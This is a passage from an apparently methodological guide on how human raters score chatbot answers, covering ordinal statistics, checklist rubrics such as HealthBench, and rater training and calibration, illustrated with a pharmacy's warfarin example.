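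Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, make a similar case. They cite simulations in which analysis of variance gave sound results even when the data broke its assumptions, unless the groups' variances were extremely unequal. Rank tests ignore the size of differences, so they are more likely to miss small effects. Carifio and Perla also argue that the sum of several items can behave like interval data even if the individual items don't, just as a molecule has properties that its atoms lack. Their rule of thumb is to use at least eight related items.

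Another argument for the mean, noted in *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, is that researchers can estimate a difference in means without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions, while ordinal methods often depend on stronger assumptions than their users think.

This defence is convincing when the question is whether two mean scores differ. If A and B kept the same proportions of scores over a thousand answers, a t-test would correctly find that A's mean was higher. But B would still be worth more to the user, whatever simulations of error rates show. The defence is also weaker for single items, which Carifio and Perla say researchers should analyse only very rarely. Liddell and Kruschke go further, arguing that averaging several ordinal items doesn't solve the problem either.

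*Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (Novikova, Lemon and Rieser, 2016) shows how easily researchers overextend the defence of averaging. The paper measured informativeness, naturalness and phrasing with one item each, but justified reporting means by citing Carifio and Perla, along with Norman's claim that parametric methods carry "no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". Five years later, Rieser co-wrote a paper arguing that researchers should analyse ordinal ratings as ordinal.

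Skew in the scores also matters. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, describe one simulation study in which analysis of variance worked for symmetric scores but not for skewed ones, and another in which skew led to unacceptably high error rates. Scores that cluster near the top of the scale, like GPT-4's in the laboratory-results study, are skewed. When skew is low, analysing ratings as ordinal or as numeric often gives similar results. *Are Caption Metrics Broken* (2026) gives low skew and few scores at the ends of the scale as reasons to expect this. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), an ordinal analysis of ratings of flawed arguments led to the same main conclusions as the original analysis.

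### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression analyses scores without assuming that the steps between them are equal. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) explains the method for researchers in human-computer interaction. It assumes that each rating comes from a hidden continuous quality, as in the chatbot table above, and estimates the *cut-points* between options from the data. Suppose 10% of scores are 1 and another 15% are 2. In a standard normal distribution, 10% of values lie below −1.28 and 25% below −0.67, so −1.28 and −0.67 are rough estimates of the first two cut-points. In practice, software estimates the cut-points together with the differences between models.

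Syiem and Velloso apply the method to 102 people's ratings of how useful they found a virtual-reality training exercise. For people who practised the task themselves, the cut-points were −2.59, −1.88, −1.14 and −0.25. For people who watched an avatar that barely resembled them, the estimated average on the same scale was 0.49 lower. The model therefore predicts that about 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would give a 5. The actual shares were 62% and 35%, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

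With several raters and answers, the formula for one score is:

P(score ≤ *k*) = Φ(*c*ₖ − *m* − *r* − *a*)

Here *c*ₖ is the cut-point above option *k*, *m* is the model's average quality, *r* is the rater's leniency, and *a* is how far this answer lies above or below the model's average. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. Suppose the top cut-point is 1.5, the model's average is 0.5 and the answer is typical of the model. An average rater then has a 16% chance of giving a 5. The chance is 50% for a rater who is more lenient by 1 and 2% for a rater who is more severe by 1.

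The basic version also assumes that all models have the same spread and that switching models shifts quality by the same amount at every cut-point. Chatbots C and E break the first assumption. Models A and B break the second, because A has more answers at both ends. Researchers can relax both assumptions, but the cut-points still only describe how raters choose between options, so the user has to decide how much harm an answer rated 1 does.

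Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a major 2024 conference and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps between points on the scale. Some were tests that researchers often use specifically to avoid this assumption. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for instance, subtracts paired scores before ranking them, so it treats a drop from 5 to 3 as larger than a drop from 2 to 1. Subtracting ratings before an ordinal regression can cause the same problem. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions* (2025) uses a regression with a term for each participant, but its outcome is the rating of a machine's answer minus the rating of a therapist's.

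The practical benefit varies. When Syiem and Velloso reanalysed nine measures of workload from the virtual-reality study, they found significant differences in physical demand and stress that the original analysis had not detected. But they made 27 comparisons with the group that practised the task, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would be expected to be significant by chance.

### Many scores from one rater

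Standard tests treat every score as independent, but scores from the same rater tend to be similar. Suppose five clinicians each score 40 different answers from a chatbot, giving 200 scores, and differences in how harshly they score account for a fifth of the variation. A standard formula divides the 200 scores by 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.2, or 8.8, which gives about 23. The 200 scores are therefore about as informative about how clinicians in general would score the chatbot as single scores from 23 different clinicians. However many answers each clinician scores, none can add the equivalent of more than five independent scores.

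If three clinicians score the same forty answers, the pharmacy has 120 scores but only forty examples of the chatbot's work. Having every clinician score both chatbots cancels out differences in how harshly each one scores overall. But a clinician may still consistently prefer one chatbot's style, so the analysis may also need a term for each clinician's preference.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when researchers ignore who gave each rating. They simulated two systems by resampling the safety labels that 123 people had each given to the same 350 conversations, then made one system worse by randomly changing 30% of its labels. They tested which system agreed better with the human majority. Ignoring the raters' identities made the evidence look stronger than it was. With 5,000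 ratings, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good) was 0.019 when they ignored identities and 0.045 when they kept them.

The effect was larger in a set of social media comments that the same people had labelled in batches of 20. To detect a difference in accuracy, Pandita and colleagues needed 500 ratings if they ignored the batches and 2,500 if they accounted for them.

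### How many ratings a study needs

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. At 80% power, a study misses such a difference one time in five. Power is higher with more answers and raters, and lower when ratings are noisy or the difference is small. Researchers can estimate power before a study, though few papers report doing so.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, estimated statistical power by simulating experiments based on real ratings of computer-generated text. Each simulated experiment compared two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. Ordinal regression detected real differences more often than a linear model with the same terms, especially when ratings were noisy and differences small. It had about as much power with 50 texts as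 the linear model had with 100. With 100 texts and three ratings each, generally only ordinal regression had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three quarters of a step. Most of the real differences they estimated were smaller.

Their simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which gave ordinal regression an advantage. They also ran only 100 experiments per setting, so each estimate of power could be off by several percentage points. Their claim that ordinal models will always give more reliable results is therefore too strong. Their other advice applies whichever statistical model is used. Clear definitions, guidance and training make ratings less noisy, and a simulation before the study can show how many ratings are needed.

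Whether it helps more to add items or raters can depend on the measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human judgements. For a measure of average error, adding raters helped more than adding items, and even with 1,000 items a study needed at least 25 raters. Adding items helped more for a measure that counted how often each model came closer to the human ratings.

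A smaller calculation can suit a specific study. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) planned for five physicians and calculated that each needed to complete at least 84 evaluations for 80% power, assuming that scores would spread evenly over the five options. A team that expects mostly 4s and 5s should use a more realistic distribution, preferably from a pilot.

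### What to report instead of a bare mean

Suppose the pharmacy gives two chatbots the same forty questions, and the final accuracy scores are as follows:

| Score | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean score | 4.35 | 4.25 |

The means slightly favour the first chatbot, but 10% of its answers got the worst score, while none of the second chatbot's did. With the user's values from the earlier example, the first chatbot is worth 8.75 and the second 9.25. The pharmacy should publish the full distribution so that readers can apply their own values. It should also report the share of worst scores separately, along with how many answers the raters couldn't judge and how many raters scored each answer.

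*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a difference in three ways. Raters scored how well labels fitted various concepts. The mean score was 3.98 for labels written by a language model and 3.50 for labels written by people, and the shares scoring 4 or 5 were 79% and 63%. In an ordinal regression with terms for raters and concepts, the estimated odds of a higher score were 2.38 times as high for the model's labels, with a 95% interval from 1.23 to 4.01. Together, these figures show the size and uncertainty of the difference much better than the means alone, but none of them shows how often a label got the worst score.

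Rates of rare failures also need intervals. The first chatbot got the worst score on four of its forty answers, so its true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 24%. The second got none, but its true rate could still be as high as 9%. If the four worst scores were on different questions and each was equally likely to go to either chatbot, one chatbot would get all four an eighth of the time. The rates also depend on which questions the pharmacy chose, and it chose to include ten about drug interactions. If all four dangerous answers were to those ten questions, the first chatbot failed on 40% of them, and the pharmacy should test both chatbots on many more drug interactions before choosing one.

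## Replacing one broad score with a list of specific questions

A rater scoring the warfarin answer for accuracy has to check every statement, judge how serious each error is and combine these judgments into one number. Two raters who spot the same error can still choose different numbers. With a yes/no checklist, raters answer several narrower questions, and a rule chosen in advance converts their responses into a score.

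### Five questions about warfarin

The pharmacist could replace the accuracy and completeness items with the questions below, worded so that "yes" is always the better mark:

| Question | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the answer advise against ibuprofen? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does it explain that ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of bleeding? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Does it recommend paracetamol as the safer painkiller? | Yes | Yes |
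| 4. Does it warn that regular use of paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin? | No | No |
| 5. Is it free of false statements that could change what the patient does? | No | Yes |

The pharmacy also needs a rule for combining the marks. Counting each "yes" as one point would give the first chatbot 3 out of 5. But an answer that allowed ibuprofen for a few days and got everything else right would also score 3, since it would fail only questions 1 and 5. The pharmacy therefore rejects any answer with a "no" on question 1 or 5, and gives the others one point for each "yes" on questions 2, 3 and 4. This rule rejects the first chatbot's answer and gives the second chatbot 2 out of 3.

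Question 4 also helps the raters. If the two doctors who gave the first chatbot a 5 for accuracy had read the question first, they would probably have noticed that the chatbot denied the interaction between paracetamol and warfarin.

Good questions are hard to write. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for law and other professional work, required each criterion to cover exactly one thing and to be clear enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer meets it. Independent experts then reviewed the lists and endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. "Appropriately recommends urgent care", an example from *ExecRubrics* (2026), would fail PRBench's clarity requirement because one rater may accept a same-day appointment while another expects an ambulance. When criteria are this vague, raters may fall back on their overall impression, which makes the list little better than a single score.

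### Google's comparison of the two formats

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), by a team at Google, compares yes/no questions with Likert items. The answers being rated were about diabetes, heart disease and obesity, and drew on users' health data, including readings from wearable devices. The team rewrote broad items as a much longer list of yes/no questions, which it called a "Precise Boolean" rubric. Experts, non-experts and an automated judge used both formats to score the answers. Agreement, measured with the ICC, was significantly higher for the yes/no questions.

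The full list took too long to complete, so the team made an adaptive version that left out irrelevant questions. Three medical experts decided by majority which questions applied. With the shortened lists, rater agreement stayed as high as with the full list, and rating took about half as long as with the Likert items. The team then had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro choose the questions. Its choices matched the experts' 77% of the time, and rater agreement improved as much as before.

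Rater agreement can't show whether Gemini dropped the right questions, though, because raters can't disagree about a question they never see. Gemini also saw the chatbot's answer when choosing which questions to drop. If an answer to the warfarin patient didn't mention any alternative to ibuprofen, a model might drop question 3 as irrelevant, and the omission wouldn't lower the chatbot's score.

The experiment also changed both the rating options and the number of questions. Averaging more questions makes a score more reliable whatever the format. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, a standard formula gives about 0.83 for the average of five equally reliable questions, provided that raters' errors are independent across questions. To find out whether the yes/no format itself helps, researchers would have to compare a list of yes/no questions with the same number of Likert items.

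Metwally and McDuff also tested whether the scores track quality. A model answered health questions for 141 people with metabolic conditions twice, once with their full data and once with key measurements removed and an instruction to ignore personal data. An automated judge using the yes/no list consistently scored the second set much lower. With Likert items, the drop was smaller and inconsistent. This is better evidence for the list than agreement alone, but the test covered only an automated judge and one kind of fault. If the list includes questions about the use of personal data, an answer that ignores the data will almost automatically lose points.

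### How HealthBench was built

The Google team adapted one general list to each answer. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate list for each of its 5,000 conversations between users and chatbots. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that language models generated most of the conversations and that the developers filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency. Then 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, counted 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

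Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available.

A guide to a public version of the test, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, illustrates this with a woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. The criteria are, in slightly simplified wording:

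| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Explains why insulin is needed | 5 |
| Recommends asking a healthcare provider about the dose | 4 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |

An answer that does everything right gets 22 of 22 points, or 1.0.

One physician's list may reflect personal preferences, so HealthBench also has a smaller set of 34 criteria that several physicians validated. These criteria cover critical behaviour, such as recognising an emergency, and apply to 3,671 of the conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that physicians still disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer met these criteria.

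### Who decides what a fault costs

Suppose one answer to the woman with diabetes meets all four positive criteria but also includes made-up clinical information. It gets 14 of 22 points, or 0.64. Another answer has no made-up information but leaves out her fear of needles and the advice about the dose, so it gets 12 points, or 0.55. Many doctors would prefer the second answer, but the weights give the first a higher score.

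Overlapping criteria can change the weights without anyone noticing. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's medical assistant on HealthBench. In one conversation, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding despite treatment. One criterion gives 10 points for an early instruction to call for emergency help, and another takes away 10 for failing to give one. The assistant recommended fluids, worth 7 points, but left out both the call for help and the dose of the clotting treatment. It scored −3 out of 25 points, or −0.12. Without the penalty, it would have scored 0.28. Leaving out the call for help lowered the score by 20 points, although neither criterion is worth more than 10. The physicians may have intended this, but a reader would have to compare the criteria to notice it.

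Ravichandran and colleagues' formula raises any negative score for an answer to zero, so a harmful answer lowers a model's overall score no more than a useless one does. Inspect Evals keeps negative scores for individual answers and raises only a negative average to zero.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians set the weights without a transparent rationale and didn't link the criteria to medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes it easier to check why a criterion is on the list. But a guideline that warns about paracetamol and warfarin doesn't settle whether an answer should lose three points or six for omitting the warning. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, prioritizes safety more openly. An answer gains 6 points for passing one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for failing a formatting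 criterion.

Equal weights have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues gave each of their 2,500 Chinese medical cases 30 equally weighted criteria, and acknowledge that this doesn't reflect differences in how serious errors are. Their main score also gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria. Under the pharmacy's rule, an answer is rejected for a false statement about paracetamol but loses one point for a missing warning, although either error could lead the patient to take paracetamol every day.

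The best defence of weights is that a single score also involves weighting. A doctor who gives an answer a 3 has decided how much an error matters, but nobody else can see that decision. If a team publishes its criteria, weights and individual marks, a reader who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the result.

### DISCERN and PEMAT

Lists of questions for judging health information existed long before language models, but they were general enough to use for any leaflet. An expert panel developed DISCERN in 1999 for written information about treatment choices. It has 16 questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Eight are about the publication's reliability, such as whether its aims and sources are clear and whether it is balanced. Seven are about the treatments, including their benefits, their risks and what would happen without treatment. The last is an overall rating.

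Raters can't use DISCERN to judge scientific accuracy, according to *Cannabis for pain*, a survey of websites, so the first chatbot's false claim about paracetamol need not lower its score. One of the DISCERN questions listed in *Evaluation of the quality and accuracy of breast cancer knowledge* is whether the text describes how each treatment affects quality of life. A short, correct reply to the warfarin patient would lose points on this question, even though the patient only asked whether ibuprofen was safe.

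Some chatbot studies respect these limits better than others. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, on knee pain, acknowledges that it adapted DISCERN to score single chatbot answers and that the scores don't establish accuracy. *Evaluation of large language model-generated medical information on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* sensibly uses DISCERN only for treatment questions, but describes the result as a measure of accuracy and comprehensiveness.

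Researchers also disagree about what to do with the questions on sources. *Assessing the Quality, Readability, and Acceptability of AI-Generated Information*, on plastic surgery, gave ChatGPT low scores and attributed them partly to its lack of references. It also noted the argument that DISCERN doesn't suit chatbots. *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* removed three questions about sources because chatbots don't routinely give any, and replaced the overall rating with an average of the other questions. With these changes, a chatbot loses no points for leaving out sources, a fault that matters to patients, and its scores are hard to compare with those in other studies.

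The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, is closer to a yes/no checklist. Raters agree or disagree with statements about whether patients can understand the material and act on it, and the score is the percentage of statements they agree with. It is useful for judging clarity, but it doesn't test accuracy either. The first chatbot's most dangerous sentence, "You can take paracetamol every day for as long as your knee hurts", could raise its score because it is easy to understand and tells the patient exactly what to do.

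With a general instrument, unlike a case-specific list, a team doesn't have to write new questions and can compare very different texts using the same ones. The pharmacy could use PEMAT for clarity alongside its own questions about content.

### Checking an answer piece by piece

Researchers can also divide the answer into pieces and have raters judge each one. In an early comparison, *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this method against whole-summary ratings on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. For the first method, three raters judged whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. With scores converted to a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters averaged 14.0 for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause-based ratings.

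Some of this improvement is arithmetic, because a disagreement about one clause in a 20-clause summary changes the score by only 5 points. For the stories, the whole-summary ratings also came from an earlier study with different raters. But the clause-by-clause scores gave more precise estimates of how well automatic measures correlated with human judgement. On the biomedical summaries, the uncertainty in these correlations fell from 0.35 to 0.15, which suggests that the scores hadn't simply moved closer together. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

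The benefit depends on which quality raters judge. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions. Physicians had written a third of the answers, and two language models had written the rest. Three of the raters judged each answer as a whole and also judged up to six randomly chosen sentences from it. The table shows their agreement as a coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last two columns show agreement on the marks for individual sentences and on the whole-answer verdicts derived from those marks.

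| Quality | Whole answer | Individual sentences | Verdict from sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

A rater can often check a fact in a single sentence, but may need the whole answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant. Checking individual sentences won't reveal a missing warning, so Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks. Question 4 in the pharmacy's list is an example.

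Rating answers sentence by sentence instead of as a whole also changed the ranking. For correctness, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 as a whole and 0.99 by sentence. GPT-4's scored 0.92 and 0.98, and those of the other model, Llama, scored 0.93 both times. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers favoured the models' longer replies. Raters may instead have taken off points for information the physicians left out, which makes an answer incomplete but not incorrect. Either way, the whole-answer scores probably reflected something besides correctness.

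### Easier questions can raise agreement

Suppose a third chatbot's answer meets the first four of the pharmacy's criteria but also suggests a wintergreen muscle rub, adding that a cream can't affect warfarin. This is false, because enough of the active ingredient can pass through the skin to strengthen warfarin's effect. Only the pharmacist knows this. On the accuracy scale, the two doctors give the answer a 5 and the pharmacist gives it a 3, so one of the three pairs of raters agrees. On the list, all three raters agree on questions 1 to 4 and split on question 5, so 13 of the 15 pairs of marks match. Agreement rises from 33% to 87%, but the raters are still as divided about the only serious error.

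If nearly every answer gets a "yes" on a question, or on a whole list of questions, the raters' marks will mostly match but won't help to tell good answers from bad ones. Those matches raise some agreement coefficients and lower others. In *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, raters used a 22-item list to assess how people scrubbed and put on gowns and gloves, and their ICC was 0.99. One analysis excluded the two items about putting on the right and left glove because every participant had done both.

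Medical educators have long debated whether examiners should tick off a trainee's steps or rate the whole performance. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found that a checklist had poor reliability, so dividing a judgement into steps doesn't guarantee agreement. The checklist scores correlated at only 0.19 with examiners' overall ratings and had no significant correlation with a knowledge test, while the overall ratings correlated at 0.27 with the test. These figures don't show that the checklist measured the wrong skill, because an unreliable measure can't correlate strongly with anything.

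Other studies are more favourable to checklists. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound and found that the checklist was more reliable than the overall rating, and that both distinguished levels of expertise. The checklist items had five options, which the researchers thought might explain why it did better than the yes/no lists in earlier studies. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, on student examinations in Saudi Arabia, found that checklist and overall scores generally rose together, though how closely depended on the task.

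A fair test of a list therefore needs answers with known faults, like the ones with missing health data in Google's experiment. The pharmacy could plant errors in some answers and compare how often raters catch them when they use the list and when they use the accuracy scale. It should include errors that the list's author didn't know about, since the list has an advantage with the others.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

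Nobody at the pharmacy thought of muscle rubs when writing the list, so without question 5 the third chatbot would get full marks. Question 5 is there to catch errors the list's writers didn't anticipate, but like the original accuracy item, it works only if the rater recognises the error.

Raters can help find missing questions if they also write comments and give an overall score. When an answer passes every question but gets a low overall score, the list probably lacks a question. If a pharmacy's list lacked a question about muscle rubs, for example, the pharmacy could add one, but its raters would have to go back and apply it to every answer they had already scored to keep the totals comparable.

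A list can also contain too many criteria. On HealthBench, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13, while the best comparison models scored 0.49, according to Inspect Evals. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the study's cases, other physicians judged that the answers met 34% of the criteria on average. The 11 models tested met between 40% and 52%, even though an especially strict automated judge graded their answers.

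The physicians may have left out things that patients need, but they also answered without seeing the lists, and doctors tend to write briefly. Expert reference answers in *WHBench* averaged 94 words, while models typically used 200 to 500. With 30 criteria to meet, a longer answer has more chances to score, even if the patient won't read all of it. HealthBench Professional, a later version with 525 cases for clinicians, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). A list could also penalize unnecessary material, but raters would have to agree on what is unnecessary.

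### The work of writing and marking lists

The physicians in *CQA-Eval* took about 240 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate six of its sentences. They found rating sentences harder and more mentally demanding, but also less frustrating. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating a whole answer, and the scores correlated above 0.8 with those from six. Krishna and colleagues found that scores based on half of a summary's clauses were close to those based on all of them, although the standard deviation between raters rose by 30–40%.

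Sampling is risky when a single error matters. If one of an answer's six sentences is dangerous, a rater who sees three at random will miss it half the time. Leaving questions off a yes/no list carries the same risk, so the pharmacy shouldn't drop question 1 to save time.

Writing the lists can take longer than using them to mark answers. Zheng and colleagues estimate that physicians took 8 to 16 hours to write each case, depending on its difficulty, and another 2 to 4 hours to review it. At that rate, writing all 2,500 cases took roughly 30,000 hours. These cases were more elaborate than the pharmacy's questions, but the pharmacist would still need to research and test forty lists.

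A team that only wants to know which system is better may not need a list of questions. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank long research reports by overall quality and separately judge qualities such as relevance and citation support. They concluded that overall preferences are best suited to comparing systems, but that assessing particular qualities requires separate judgements.

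If the pharmacy wrote five checklist questions for each of the forty patient questions, three clinicians scoring two chatbots would have to give 1,200 marks. It could instead write checklists only for the ten patient questions about drug interactions, where the pharmacist knows which warnings a good answer needs and a missed error could do the most harm. That would take 300 marks, and the clinicians could score the answers to the other thirty with the accuracy and completeness scales.

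## Training raters and calibrating them against each other

The pharmacy now has a rating guide and ten yes/no checklists, but its three clinicians haven't used either. One may think an error "could change what the patient does" only if the patient would take a different medicine, while another also counts taking the right medicine for too long. Training is meant to expose such differences before they affect the results.

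### Practice before the main scoring

Training usually starts with the guide and some worked examples, which are answers with a score and the reason for it. One example might be the first chatbot's answer about warfarin, with its 3 for accuracy. The raters then score practice answers and discuss their scores in a calibration round. If the discussion reveals that the guide is unclear, the organisers revise it and test the new version on a second set of answers.

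Suppose a practice question asks whether a patient can drink alcohol while taking the antibiotic amoxicillin. The chatbot correctly says that a moderate amount is fine, but wrongly adds that the patient must take every dose with food. The family doctor gives the answer a 4 for accuracy because the mistake is harmless. The pharmacist gives it a 3 because the guide allows a 4 only for errors that couldn't change what the patient does, and this one would make the patient eat before every dose. The pharmacist has followed the guide, but all three clinicians think the answer deserves a 4, so the pharmacy changes the wording to "could change what the patient does in a way that affects their health". The second round should use new answers, because raters could repeat the scores they had agreed on for the old ones.

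Rewriting a guide can greatly improve agreement between raters. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two people with experience of teaching English marked learners' writing in three batches. After the first batch, the researchers rewrote the guide's instructions on which words to highlight, and the raters then agreed on this much more often. But both raters had co-written the paper and had more practice by then, so the new wording may not explain all of the improvement.

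### Frame-of-reference training

There are several kinds of rater training, and Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, describe four:

- *Frame-of-reference training* teaches raters a shared standard for each level of quality, usually by having them score examples and discuss how their scores compare with a reference score.
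- *Rater error training* warns raters about common mistakes, such as being too lenient.
- *Performance dimension training* explains what each dimension covers, for example that a missing warning counts under completeness and not accuracy.
- *Behavioural observation training* teaches raters to notice and remember relevant details. For written answers, this could mean underlining every factual claim before scoring.

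Raters who have been warned about an error still need to know the right score. If the family doctor learns that she is too lenient, she might take a point off every answer. The warfarin answer would drop from 5 to 4, still above its reference score of 3, and an answer that deserved its 5 would also drop to 4. In frame-of-reference training, she would see the warfarin answer with its reference score and an explanation of the interaction with paracetamol. She could then spot the same fault in other answers without lowering scores that were already correct.

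This only works if the reference scores are right, because the training would otherwise teach all three clinicians the same mistake.

### The QUEST procedure

To calibrate raters under QUEST, the evaluation framework of Tam and colleagues, the organisers write a guide, train the raters, have them score a small set of answers, discuss disagreements and refine the guide. In the hypothetical case of the emergency department notes, four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist receive two hours of training and then score ten practice summaries, with the original medical records to check them against. After a discussion of how well the raters agreed, the organisers update the guide, and the raters do the final scoring over two weeks.

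The raters in this example never try out the updated guide before the final scoring, so nobody knows whether the changes helped. Ten summaries also can't cover many kinds of error. A rare but dangerous error, such as a wrong dose, may not appear unless the organisers include it on purpose.

If raters agree too little, QUEST calls for repeating the revision, training and scoring until they reach a consensus, such as a Cohen's kappa of 0.7 or above. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. Seven raters form 21 pairs, and QUEST doesn't specify whether every pair has to reach 0.7 or only the average.

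### Stopping when agreement looks good

Letting raters repeat a test until they pass makes their agreement look better than it is. Suppose two raters mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable, half of the answers are acceptable, and the raters match on 75% of them in the long run. They would match on 50% by chance, so their true kappa is 0.5. If passing requires a kappa of 0.7, they need at least nine matches on ten practice answers, which will happen by luck about a quarter of the time. If they try again with ten new answers each time and never improve, they have a better than even chance of passing within three rounds. Their kappa in the round they pass will typically be about 0.8.

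Larger practice sets make raters less likely to pass by luck. With forty answers, the same raters would pass a given round by luck about 10% of the time. The organisers should still use the practice result only to decide when to start. They should report the agreement between independent scores in the main round, even if it is lower than in practice.

The agreement figure is even less meaningful if raters rescore answers they have already discussed. Two raters who disagreed about three of ten answers may now match on all ten and still disagree about three of the next ten.

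*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) shows how much the rating procedure can affect results when people judge whether published papers match a model's predictions about future research. In an earlier study, the raters had reconciled their judgements. In the follow-up, eight people worked without seeing an automated judge's verdicts, and the results changed greatly. Kappa was only 0.135 on the 30 core pairs of predictions and papers that at least two people had judged. These raters had received only brief instructions, while the automated judge had defined levels and examples, so the lack of discussion may not be the main reason for the low agreement.

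### Calibration in chatbot studies

Few studies describe how they trained their raters, but some recent ones do. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, tested five chatbots on questions about diabetic nerve pain. Four doctors and a nurse first independently scored 25 practice answers to questions that weren't in the main test. They then met to discuss their differences, including how to tell an incomplete answer from an unsafe one. An answer counted as unsafe only if it could plausibly cause harm, as advice to soak numb feet in warm water could.

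The raters then scored 300 answers independently, and the researchers locked these scores before any discussion. Kappa was 0.874 for safety, and the ICC was between 0.874 and 0.881 for the other three qualities. Gu and colleagues were right to exclude the practice scores from these figures, but publishing them separately would have shown readers how well the raters agreed before the practice discussion.

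Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, used a similar procedure for questions about mouth ulcers, and one researcher worked on both studies. Five dental clinicians received a manual, worked examples and a list of what each answer should contain, then practised on answers to five questions. In the main round, kappa was 0.855 for safety. The ICC for six other measures was between 0.852 and 0.858, a surprisingly narrow range for qualities as different as empathy and the disclosure of sources. The raters could see which chatbot had written each answer, so shared opinions about the chatbots may have raised agreement. The raters later discussed each disagreement until they all agreed, which, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, can hide how uncertain raters were.

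Agreement was lower in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes no practice scoring. Its three specialist raters had a training session and a manual with examples. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.535 to 0.759 across five qualities. Practice might explain the difference, but so might the detailed lists of expected content that raters had in the other two studies.

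### Testing raters instead of training them

Some researchers screen their raters. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) had 15 people per language rate how certain 15 model-written answers sounded, then kept the six in each language whose ratings best matched the researchers' own.

*Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which evaluated language models' feedback on people's stories, both trained and screened its raters. Raters completed a tutorial and had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated. After every batch, the researchers checked each rater's speed and agreement with others, and if either was unusual, they graded that rater's work by hand. They discarded the work of raters who failed this review, and other raters redid about 360 responses.

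These checks catch careless raters, but they can also exclude someone who knows more than the people who set the test. If the two doctors had written a quiz without knowing that paracetamol can interact with warfarin, the pharmacist would have lost marks for giving the correct answer.

### Rating conversations about suicide

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, provides a more detailed example of calibration. Researchers at the mental health company Spring Health developed it. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time, even with "neutral" and "missed opportunity" counted as the same rating. Belli and colleagues thought that the clinicians had received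 too little training and that the differences between rating options were unclear.

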